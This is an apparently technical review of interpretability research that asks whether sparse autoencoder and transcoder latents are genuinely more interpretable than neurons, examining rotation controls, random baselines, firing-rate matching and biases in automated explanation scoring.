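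They applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They drew a random rotation Q, replaced each activation vector f(x) with Qf(x), and counted the unique detectors again. The rotated layer had 80% fewer. They also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers of Q, and the count fell as the rotation grew. If the default axes were no better than random ones, rotation should have changed which concepts the layer detects but not how many.

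The rotation removes no information, since the rest of the network could undo it. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also tests whether a network can learn to use the rotated layer. Retraining the later layers on rotated activations gave an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. The network can therefore perform about equally well with axes that people find much harder to interpret.

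The longer paper also has a direct example of why the two methods disagree. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated unit looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset the unit overlapped with the labels less than the best single neuron did. Szegedy and colleagues would have seen only the consistent images.

Bau and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of locations, which means a neuron can't do better than a rotated unit just by being active less often. The procedure and the network are also the same for both, so the result is good evidence that the axes of this layer are special.

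The 80% figure is a drop in the number of different concepts that units match. That number falls when fewer units match a label, but also when several units match the same label, so the share of rotated units that detect something may have dropped by less. The method also misses any concept without a label in Broden, as Bau and colleagues point out. They found that the choice of threshold for the ratio did not affect how networks ranked, but the size of the rotation effect could still depend on it.

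Later experiments in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* support the main finding. They repeat the full rotation ten times on each of two further AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors falls in both. Three networks trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. But adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number while slightly improving accuracy. One suggested reason is that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the layer's axes. If so, whether concepts line up with neurons depends on how the network is trained, and a result from one architecture may not carry over to another.

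### When a direction's meaning changes with the text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For each sentence, they took a 768-coordinate vector from the model's final layer and treated each coordinate as a neuron. They then looked for the ten sentences with the highest values for a given neuron in each of four collections of text.

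Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and opened with a date, while those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen.

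| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The low figure for random sentences shows that the annotators were not finding patterns everywhere, so the top sentences do have something in common, for random directions as well as for neurons. But with so few sets, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points between neurons and random directions, and perhaps one of 20.

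Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion largely by clustering. BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of a direction often come from one cluster and share a topic. The four collections also occupy regions of the space distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell them apart with high accuracy. Changing the collection therefore changes which cluster lies furthest along the direction.

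The earlier example with four kinds of image works the same way. If we remove all the cats, the top images for v become cars, and v looks like a car detector. The cat neuron's readings for the other three kinds are all scattered around 0, so without cats its top images are a mixture with no theme. A unit that detects one thing should show no pattern on data that lacks that thing, whereas an arbitrary direction will often show a new one. Testing on a second dataset is therefore more informative than looking at more examples from the first.

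A few unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. Among the Quora questions, the 1% that lie furthest from the others take up 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric is in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so these outliers don't fully explain it.

They did find some directions with a stable meaning. They sorted the sentences in each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single collection, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For about 1.6% of pairs, the frequency rose in all four collections or fell in all four, which would almost never happen by chance. So BERT's activation space has consistent directions,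 but looking at the ten sentences with the highest activation is a poor way to find them.

Bau and colleagues found that neurons were much more interpretable than random directions, while Bolukbasi and colleagues found no difference. The results may differ partly because the two studies used different layers, as well as different methods. The neuron basis is privileged in the AlexNet layer that Bau and colleagues studied, but not in BERT's residual stream, where Bolukbasi and colleagues got their sentence vectors. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar result for the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, where coordinates did no better than random directions on an automated measure of interpretability. These residual-stream results provide little evidence about the neurons inside an MLP.

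### Searching for directions that score well

Automatic scoring made it possible to test large numbers of MLP neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the simulation score and used GPT-4 to explain and score every neuron in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

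Bills and colleagues also used the score to search for directions that score higher, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. The search starts from a random direction and repeats two steps. First, GPT-4 explains the direction and predicts its activations. The search then holds these predictions fixed and adjusts the direction so that its actual activations correlate better with them. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. They scored higher than about 98.5% of the neurons that the original method had explained.

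The adjustment step is close to a familiar statistical method. If sₜ is the predicted activation on token t and xₜ is the layer's activation vector, the direction d whose readings d · xₜ correlate best with sₜ is

d ∝ C⁻¹ cov(x, s),

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, assumed to be invertible. This is the direction that linear regression would find. In effect, the search writes a description of some text and then looks for the direction that best predicts whether the description applies.

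The search therefore shows that the layer has directions that fit short explanations much better than its neurons do. GPT-4 explained both, which is evidence that its limits alone don't account for the neurons' low scores. But the comparison favours the directions, because the search chose them to maximise the score while the neurons were fixed. Regression may also easily recover a concept from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. The score of 0.718 is best understood as what is possible when the basis is fitted to the explanation procedure.

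Later work was also less favourable to the neuron explanations themselves. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests whether a neuron fires on all inputs that fit its explanation and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect their explanations implied.

One response is to stop asking for a single explanation of each neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the text that activates a neuron as a mixture of several groups, D₁ to D_K, and looks for the best explanation of each:

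Eₖ* = argmax Score(E, Dₖ) over possible explanations E.

Allowing several explanations per neuron makes sense if a neuron responds to several distinct things. But a comparison with other bases would have to allow every unit the same number of explanations, because even the random direction v would be easy to describe with two, "cats" and "cars".

### Sparse autoencoders against four baselines

Cunningham and colleagues used the simulation score to compare SAE latents in Pythia-70M's residual stream with the stream's coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. ICA looks for directions along which the activations are statistically independent, and in practice it favours directions where their distribution is far from a bell curve.

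For each unit, the researchers gave GPT-4 five of the 64-token fragments with the highest activations and asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict activations on five other high-activation fragments and five random ones. For the coordinates and random directions, they set negative activations to zero. They scored 150 units per method in each layer.

The latents scored higher on average than all four baselines in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. They did about as well as ICA in layer 4 and hardly any better than the alternatives in layer 5, the last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, and also that the explanation procedure may suit those layers less, since later units are often easier to explain by their effect on the output. So even the original result does not support a claim about SAE latents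 at all depths.

Scores also varied widely around the average. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. One of the higher-scoring explanations was about the letter W, and the one with the negative score was about actions performed by a subject or object.

Half of the test fragments in this procedure come from the top of a unit's activation range, where an arbitrary direction can look as good as a real detector. Suppose an explainer sees the top images for the random direction v and writes "cats", and a scorer then predicts 1 for cats and 0 for everything else. If we set negative readings to zero and ignore the variation within each kind of image, the correlation for v is 0.75 on random images and 0.87 when half the test images are top-ranking cats, compared with 1 in both cases for the cat neuron.

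Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring using only random fragments. All the scores were much lower, but the latents still consistently beat the baselines, especially in early layers. The choice of top fragments for scoring therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, though GPT-4 still wrote its explanations from top fragments. The small random sample contains few strong activations of rarely active units, so Cunningham and colleagues think these scores understate how interpretable the latents are.

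SAE latents scored well even in dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions. This complicates the usual interpretation, that SAEs work because they separate features in superposition. A dictionary that small can't recover a full set of overlapping features, so the interpretability of its latents doesn't depend on having more units than dimensions.

Units with more skewed and heavy-tailed activations also tended to score higher, although the correlations were only around 0.2. Superposition could explain this, because a direction that mixes many independent features should have activations close to a bell curve, while one that isolates a single rare feature should not. This would also explain why ICA was the strongest baseline. But long-tailed activations may be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the network's features, and a correlation can't distinguish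 between the two explanations. Cunningham and colleagues did find that making the PCA and ICA directions as sparse as the latents closed only a small part of the gap.

In MLPs, the method found many latents that scored higher than neurons, but many others never fired. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score. An average over the scored latents therefore excludes those that were rarely or never active, whereas the average for neurons required no such filtering.

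### A reading method that improves random matrices

Comparisons can also go wrong when the reading method changes. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) give an example in an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The logit lens, the older method they wanted to improve, multiplies a vector from the middle of a language model by the matrix that the model uses at the end to produce its predictions. The result is a list of tokens that the vector promotes. The tuned lens first applies a learned transformation to the vector, to correct for differences in how early and late layers represent information.

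Researchers had used the logit lens to interpret a model's weights as well as its activations. They took a vector from a weight matrix, looked at its top tokens, and often found a theme such as prepositions or countries. Belrose and colleagues wanted to know whether the tuned lens made such lists more coherent. They scored each list by the average similarity of its tokens:

I = (1/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E(tᵢ) · E(tⱼ),

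where t₁ to tₖ are the top tokens and E(t) is a vector of length 1 that represents the token's meaning, taken from a separate pretrained model. For comparison, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix at random and scored the result in the same way. The scores below are for a small Pythia model.

| Source of the vectors | Logit lens, trained weights | Logit lens, shuffled weights | Tuned lens, trained weights | Tuned lens, shuffled weights |
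|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output (right singular vectors) | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| MLP input (columns) | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| MLP output (rows) | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.153 |

The tuned lens raises every score for the trained weights and doubles one of them. But it also raises the scores for the shuffled weights, which contain nothing that the model learned in that matrix. For the attention output, shuffled weights under the tuned lens score as high as trained weights under the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues warn that leaving out the random matrices would make the improvement look much larger than it is. The scores for shuffled weights plausibly rise because the learned transformation moves many different vectors towards related tokens, whatever the vectors contain.

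The proper measure is the gap between trained and shuffled weights. Belrose and colleagues describe this gap as consistently larger under the tuned lens, but their figures show it was larger for five of the eight types of vector they tested and smaller for three, including the MLP output rows. They also note that most of the singular vectors they examined were no more coherent than random ones, and that a minority with high scores accounted for the difference in averages.

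The experiment used weights and lists of tokens, so we can't infer from it how much an explanation score for SAE latents would rise on random directions. But it shows that changing the procedure can raise a basis's score even when there is no meaning to find. Anyone who proposes a better explainer, or a better way to choose examples, can check for this by also running the new procedure on random directions.

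### Changing the network and keeping the raters

The opposite experiment holds the procedure fixed and changes the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) did this in *Softmax Linear Units*, which they published before *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted to train language models whose features line up with neurons, and to do so they changed the nonlinearity in the MLP. The new function, SoLU, is

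SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where the softmax turns the layer's values into positive weights that add up to 1, and each value is multiplied by its own weight. Large values therefore suppress small ones. The vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that uses a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, with (4, 0, 0, 0) staying close to (4, 0, 0, 0), but one spread over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

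On its own, this change made the models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU, which rescales the whole vector. They then trained pairs of models, one with SoLU and one without, at five sizes from 1 to 64 layers.

Some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages where it fired strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about one standard error at this sample size.

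The raters, instructions and time limit were the same for both models, so differences in procedure cannot explain the result. SoLU changed something about the neurons that the raters could detect. OpenAI also reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of automatic explanations. Together with the rotation experiment, these results are evidence against the strongest form of the procedure view, which holds that the score does not depend on how a network arranges its activations.

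But it is less clear that SoLU made the neurons respond to fewer things. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU came out about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so part of the benefit did not come from SoLU. Elhage and colleagues also found signs that SoLU hides some features by shrinking them, and that the normalisation step then makes them large enough for the rest of the network to use. The raters looked only at the strongest activations before normalisation, so they would rarely have seen these hidden features.

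The mathematics shows how much this depends on where one reads the activations. Layer normalisation ignores the overall scale of its input, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

A model that used x · exp(x) in place of SoLU would therefore compute exactly the same outputs, but its neurons could have different top examples. Suppose one token produces the values (4, 0, 0, 0) and another produces (5, 5, 0, 0). Under SoLU, the first neuron's activation is about 3.8 on the first token and 2.5 on the second. Under x · exp(x), the order reverses, with about 218 on the first and 742 on the second. SoLU favours tokens on which one neuron stands out, and those may well be easier to explain.

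Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper. They had hoped that a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active would usually respond only to that thing when weakly active too, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for networks designed to have clean top activations. They no longer considered the measure a good guide for choosing architectures. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by many of the same researchers, instead examined examples from the whole range of activations.

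## Neurons made as sparse as learned features

SoLU may have made neurons easier to explain by suppressing their weaker activations, but an SAE suppresses its latents far more thoroughly. In the SAEs with 131,000 latents that Paulo and colleagues scored, between 30 and 66 latents fire on an average token, depending on the layer, so the average latent fires on only 0.02% to 0.05% of tokens. MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from the same family, fire much more often, exceeding an activation threshold on 10% to 25% of tokens, according to *do we need sparsity afterall*.

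The latents may score higher only because they rarely fire. Forty passages can cover most of what a rarely active unit responds to, but only a small part of what a neuron responds to if it fires on every fifth token. Rarely active units are also easier to test, since a unit that fires often leaves few passages to use as negatives. One way to check is to make the neurons as sparse as the latents and score them again.

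### Keeping only the largest activations

Top-k sparsification does this without any training. On each token t, it ranks the layer's neurons by activation and sets all but the k highest to zero:

ãᵢ(t) = aᵢ(t) if aᵢ(t) is among the k largest activations on token t, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a layer has six neurons and k is 2. On one token the activations are (0.9, 0.1, −1.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0), and the rule turns them into (0.9, 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0). On the next token they are (0.5, 2.0, 0.1, 1.5, 0, 0.2), which become (0, 2.0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0). The explainer and scorer then treat each neuron as active only on tokens where the rule kept its activation.

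Whether a neuron is kept depends on the other neurons' activations. The fourth neuron counts as active at 0.4 on the first token, while the first neuron counts as silent at 0.5 on the second. If a neuron's activations never exceed 1 in a layer where 32 others regularly reach 10, it is never in the top 32, however clear its pattern is. A neuron whose activation is always near 10 may be kept on every token.

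The rule also deletes the −1.2, the activation furthest from zero on the first token. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, each MLP neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative, and the next matrix multiplies negative values just as it does positive ones. Ranking activations by absolute size would keep the strongly negative ones. Paulo and colleagues describe keeping the "most activated" neurons and don't mention absolute values.

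An SAE learns directions that let a few active latents reconstruct the layer, but a language model isn't trained to make 32 neurons per layer sufficient. Keeping only the top k neurons can match an SAE's sparsity while losing much more of what the layer represents.

### The scores after sparsification

Paulo and colleagues scored neurons with k = 256 and k = 32, and compared them with SAE latents and two random baselines: explanations assigned to the wrong units, and an SAE with untrained directions.

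| Units | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Random top-k SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
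| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on MLP outputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |

In Gemma, keeping 32 neurons instead of 256 raises the medians by 0.03 and 0.02. The improvement is real but small, and the neurons still score well below both SAEs. On fuzzing, the top 32 neurons score 0.11 above the 0.51 that random explanations get, while the smaller SAE's latents score 0.22 above it.

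The neurons' and latents' scores overlap a lot, despite the difference in medians. A quarter of the top-32 neurons score at least 0.70 on fuzzing, while a quarter of the smaller SAE's latents score 0.63 or less. The overlap is smaller on detection, where the neurons' upper quartile is 0.64 and the latents' lower quartile is 0.59. Many neurons are therefore easier to explain than many latents, even though the typical latent is clearly easier to explain than the typical neuron.

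Llama's neurons do much worse than Gemma's, and sparsification barely helps them. Their fuzzing score is no higher than the random SAE's. The two models are similar in size and have MLPs of the same width, so there is no obvious reason for Llama's neurons to be so much less meaningful.

The Llama comparison also leaves more questions unresolved. Paulo and colleagues took their passages from the dataset they had used to train the Llama SAEs, whereas the Gemma SAEs came from elsewhere. Changing the dataset made little difference to Gemma's scores, so this probably isn't the main reason for the larger gap. But they also list the Llama SAEs with 262,000 latents in one place and 65,000 in another, and don't give the average number of active latents, so we can't tell from these figures whether Llama's sparsified neurons fire about as often as its latents.

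### Matching firing rates

For Gemma, a closer match is possible. The average firing rate is the number of units active per token divided by the total number of units. Paulo and colleagues don't specify which neurons they used. They may have used the 14,336 neurons inside each layer's MLP, just after the nonlinearity, or the 3,584 coordinates of either the residual stream or the MLP's output.

| Units | Active per token | Average firing rate |
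|---|---|---|
| Top 256 of 14,336 MLP neurons | 256 | 1.8% |
| Top 32 of 14,336 MLP neurons | 32 | 0.22% |
| Top 256 of 3,584 coordinates | 256 | 7.1% |
| Top 32 of 3,584 coordinates | 32 | 0.89% |
| SAE with 16,384 latents | 32–69 | 0.20–0.42% |
| SAE with 131,072 latents | 30–66 | 0.02–0.05% |

If these are MLP neurons, the top-32 version fires about as often as the latents of the smaller SAE, which makes this the fairest comparison in the data. The latents lead by 0.11 on both fuzzing and detection. The larger SAE's latents lead by 0.14 on fuzzing and 0.15 on detection, but they fire several times less often than the neurons. Using the smaller SAE therefore reduces the fuzzing gap by about a fifth and the detection gap by about a quarter. Firing rate may explain only part of this reduction, since the larger SAE may also have better directions.

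Reducing k from 256 to 32 makes the neurons eight times sparser and raises their fuzzing score by 0.03. At that rate, the score would reach only about 0.67 even at k = 1, where a single neuron is active on each token. This extrapolates from two points, but the trend would have to change sharply for sparsity alone to raise the score to 0.73.

To estimate the effect of easy negatives more directly, suppose a unit fires independently on each token, and its explanation fits every passage where it fires plus an equal number where it doesn't. With random negatives, this explanation would score about 0.99 on detection for a latent in the larger SAE, 0.96 for a top-32 MLP neuron and 0.61 for a top-256 one. If the neurons' main problem were overly broad explanations, lowering k from 256 to 32 should have raised their score by far more than 0.02. Real activations cluster within passages, which shrinks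 the predicted difference, but the small rise suggests that the explanations also miss many of the passages where the neurons fire.

If the neurons were instead coordinates of the residual stream or the MLP's output, the comparison would be much weaker, because they would fire at least twice as often as the smaller SAE's latents. Those coordinates also aren't a privileged basis, so their low scores would be weak evidence about neurons in the usual sense.

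Matching average firing rates is also imprecise, because a few units may fire constantly and others almost never. A better design would pair each neuron with a latent from the same layer that fires equally often, and compare scores within pairs. Existing dictionaries offer some choice of firing rates. At layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues used an MLP-output SAE with an average of 40 active latents (a 0.24% firing rate), while Neuronpedia's *9-GEMMASCOPE-MLP-16K* has the same number of latents but an average of 83 active (0.51%).

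### Units that fire rarely and mean little

The random SAE, as Paulo and colleagues describe it, has 131,072 latents with directions drawn uniformly at random, and only the 50 most active are kept on each token. Its average firing rate is 50/131,072, or 0.04%, about the same as the larger trained SAE's. But its median scores are only 0.55 and 0.54, so a low firing rate isn't enough to make units interpretable.

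The geometry explains why. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a given activation vector has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or about 0.017. The top 50 of 131,072 random directions are those more than about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.056. A random latent can therefore fire on a token whose activation vector is 87° away from it, so the tokens it fires on may have very little in common.

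This is consistent with the earlier finding that the ten sentences with the highest activations along a random direction in BERT usually share a theme. Paulo and colleagues test on passages from every decile of the activation distribution, so a theme among the top passages affects only part of the score.

The argument is weaker if a layer's activation vectors all share a large common component, as they often do in language models. The random directions closest to that component would then be in the top 50 on token after token. The average firing rate would still be 0.04%, but some latents would fire much more often and many would never fire. Latents that never fire can't be scored, so the scored ones may have been less sparse than the average implies. The firing rates of the individual random latents would show whether they were.

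The fuzzing score's formula does not favor units that fire rarely. The score is a balanced accuracy, according to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, so answering "no" every time earns 0.5 however rarely the unit fires. Rarity can raise a score only by making the passages easier to classify, and this requires the explanation to contain some information about when the unit fires.

### Adding and removing a bias

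*autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes a cruder version of this test from 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues were working with their first dictionaries. The dictionary had 2,048 latents for a layer of 2,048 MLP neurons in Pythia-70M. Its encoder adds a bias, b, before the ReLU, and training almost always made b negative. A latent with b = −2 outputs zero unless its reading exceeds 2. Such a bias removes weak, noisy activations, and the neurons in the comparison had no equivalent. The control therefore gave neurons and random directions a ReLU and a negative bias of proportional size, and also removed the bias from the latents.

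On the usual mix of strong and random fragments, the added bias did not noticeably improve scores for random directions and perhaps improved them slightly for neurons. Latents without their bias still scored clearly higher than either, so the directions the dictionary had learned mattered more than the threshold. The threshold did matter on random fragments alone, where latents without a bias became practically useless for predicting where activation rose and fell.

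A bias may also make this procedure's test harder, because the random fragments had to contain some activation. Once the bias removes a unit's weak activations, the random fragments that still qualify look more like its strongest ones and are harder to tell apart from them. The units could therefore have become clearer even if their scores stayed flat. The experiment is also small, with one MLP dictionary and between 40 and 150 units per method.

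Mixing strong and random fragments can also favour dense units. In the residual stream, the coordinates scored about as high as the latents on the mixed fragments, but when the researchers scored the strong and random fragments separately, the latents scored higher on each.

A high firing rate doesn't always hurt a unit's score, because some coordinates stay high throughout a passage, such as one consisting largely of numbers. Suppose a coordinate has activations (9, 11, 9, 11) in a strong fragment and (0, 2, 0, 2) in a random one. A scorer that predicts 10 for every token of the first and 0 for every token of the second gets a correlation of 0.98, even though it predicts none of the variation within either fragment. Correcting for sparsity in one direction only can therefore mislead.

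### What sparsity costs

Top-k fixes the number of active neurons on each token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead set every neuron below a fixed threshold to zero, and tried a range of thresholds. It compared the neurons of an 18-layer language model at Anthropic with two kinds of transcoder. The standard kind is trained separately for each layer. In the other kind, a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later layers.

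They scored the units with two tests that need no written explanation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes both in detail. In the sorting test, a language model is given the passages that most strongly activate each of two units, then a new passage, and predicts which unit is more likely to fire on it. This is hard when a unit responds to many unrelated things, or when the two units respond to nearly the same thing.

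For the contrastive test, a language model writes pairs of sentences that are as alike as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. The researchers look for units that fire on only one sentence in a pair. The scorer sees the passages that activate the unit most strongly and has to pick which of the two sentences activated it. A supposed flower unit that fires on one flower but not another will score badly. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy in both tests.

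Raising the threshold made neurons more interpretable, because their stronger activations were easier to understand. Ameisen and colleagues could choose a threshold at which the neurons scored about as high as the latents of their smallest dictionaries. This brought neurons closer to latents in interpretability than top-k did in Gemma, though the models, tests and dictionaries differ.

Raising the threshold discards more of the model's computation. A very high threshold might leave a neuron active only on the one word that activates it most strongly. The neuron would then be easy to describe, but its activations would carry little of what the next layer normally receives. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared the trade-offs between reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability. Both kinds of transcoder achieved substantially better trade-offs than neurons did at any threshold.

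When the sparse units of the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLPs entirely, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. The original model had answered all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions.

Because of this trade-off, a claim that some units are "more interpretable than neurons" should compare how much of the computation each preserves at the same score. A score of 0.7 is easy to reach by discarding most of a unit's activity. Transcoders have an advantage in this comparison because they are trained to preserve the computation with sparse activations. That advantage comes from the learned dictionary rather than the explanation procedure.

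Two sets of units can also have the same number active per token but different firing rates. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents, of which 88 are active on an average token, so the average latent fires about once in 114,000 tokens. If 88 neurons were active per token, the average neuron would fire far more often, because there are fewer neurons than latents. No sparsified set of neurons can therefore match a much wider dictionary on both measures. The number of active units matters to someone tracing a computation on one prompt, who has to read every active unit. The firing rate matters more when a scorer has to tell a unit's passages from random ones.

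Anthropic's choice of tests is another reason for caution. Its researchers kept the measures that improved most reliably as SAE training loss fell, because they were already confident that a lower loss meant better latents. This is reasonable for comparing one SAE with another, but it makes the tests agree to some extent with an objective that dictionaries are trained on and neurons aren't.

### Better explanations for neurons

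Neurons may also have seemed less interpretable because researchers tuned the explanation procedure mostly on latents. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, built a procedure for neurons instead. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to describe neurons and published its descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On automated metrics, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

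The procedure describes a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which can greatly raise simulation scores. Suppose a neuron's activation is +1 on the 1% of tokens that concern law, −1 on the 1% that concern cooking, and 0 elsewhere. A perfect description of the legal half correlates with the neuron's activations at only 0.71, because it misses the cooking. If the neuron is split by sign into two units, a description of each can reach a correlation of 1. SAE latents don't need splitting because their activations can't be negative, so splitting neurons removes a disadvantage they have relative to latents.

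It would not have raised the scores in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, though, if they ranked neurons by signed activation, because their top-k rule would already have removed most negative activations. Describing the negative side would add new units to the average, and these might score higher or lower than the positive ones.

Choi and colleagues also generate many candidate descriptions and keep the one that scores best. Some of the improvement is real, because a single sample from a language model may be poor, but some can be luck. With 200 test passages, the measured score of an explanation whose true accuracy is 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.035. Among 20 such explanations with independent errors, the highest score will be about 0.065 too high. That is more than half of the 0.11 gap between Gemma's top-32 neurons and its smaller SAE. Scoring the chosen explanation on fresh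 passages removes this bias, and generating 20 candidates for each latent as well makes the comparison fair.

It is still unclear how much of the neurons' deficit would remain after that. Matching a human expert on the same neurons doesn't settle the question, because a neuron that responds to many unrelated things is hard for both the expert and the model to describe. Llama's sparsified neurons scored barely above chance in one pipeline, while another pipeline produced expert-quality descriptions of neurons in its instruction-tuned version. The two results are compatible if experts would also score poorly on most of those neurons.

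There is some evidence that a better procedure alone would not close the gap. When Paulo and colleagues used a considerably weaker model, Llama 8B, both to explain and to score Gemma's latents, the median scores fell to 0.67 on fuzzing and detection. These were still above the 0.62 and 0.59 for sparsified neurons (the top 32) in their main comparison. However, a better procedure might help neurons more than latents, particularly if each neuron needs several descriptions.

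The more recent *NeuronScope* pursues that possibility. It splits the text that activates a neuron into groups. It criticizes earlier methods for writing a description once, or picking the best of several, without learning from the failures. Its own method feeds the neuron's actual activations back to a language model, which revises the description over several rounds to make it more precise.

*do we need sparsity afterall* changes the evidence instead of the wording by comparing a neuron's activations across prompts that differ only slightly. It reports that neurons which look polysemantic on one prompt may become interpretable across several. It also ranks 239,616 neurons in Gemma 2 2B by how their activation, multiplied by its gradient (how strongly the output responds to it), changes between prompts. The top-ranked neurons behave in a more structured way than the rest. But this ranking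 selects the best neurons, while most published scores for latents are averages over a broad sample. Anyone claiming that sparsity is unnecessary would first have to select latents with the same ranking.

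## Transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

Unlike a network's own neurons, latents are learned by a second network under pressure to be sparse. Comparing transcoders with SAEs removes this difference because both are learned dictionaries. A researcher can give them the same number of latents, keep the same number active on each token, and score them with the same pipeline. If one still scores higher, the reason can't simply be that its units are sparse and the other's are dense.

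Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, and found that the transcoders' latents were significantly more interpretable. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites this result as a reason to concentrate on transcoders.

### Two losses and an extra linear path

Let x be the vector that enters an MLP and y the vector that comes out. If we leave out the constant terms and keep only the k most active latents, an SAE trained on the MLP's output minimises

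‖y − D · TopK(Ey)‖²,

and a transcoder minimises

‖y − D · TopK(Ex)‖².

The only difference is the input to the encoder E, which is y for the SAE and x for the transcoder. The SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct and only needs to find a sparse code for it. The transcoder has to predict y from x, so it must also learn what the MLP does.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output:

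ŷ = D · TopK(Ex) + Wx + c.

Skip transcoders add a linear term Wx to address a limit of ordinary transcoders. As long as the same k latents stay active, an ordinary transcoder is a linear map that reads only k directions of the input x, so its rank is at most k. An MLP's response to small changes in its input can have a much higher rank. W doesn't have to be sparse, so it can handle whatever part of that response is the same for every input.

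Suppose that in one direction the MLP computes ½x + ReLU(x − 2). An ordinary transcoder needs one latent for ½x when x is positive and another when x is negative, so one of the two is active on almost every token. A transcoder with a linear skip connection W = ½ needs only a latent that fires when x is above 2.

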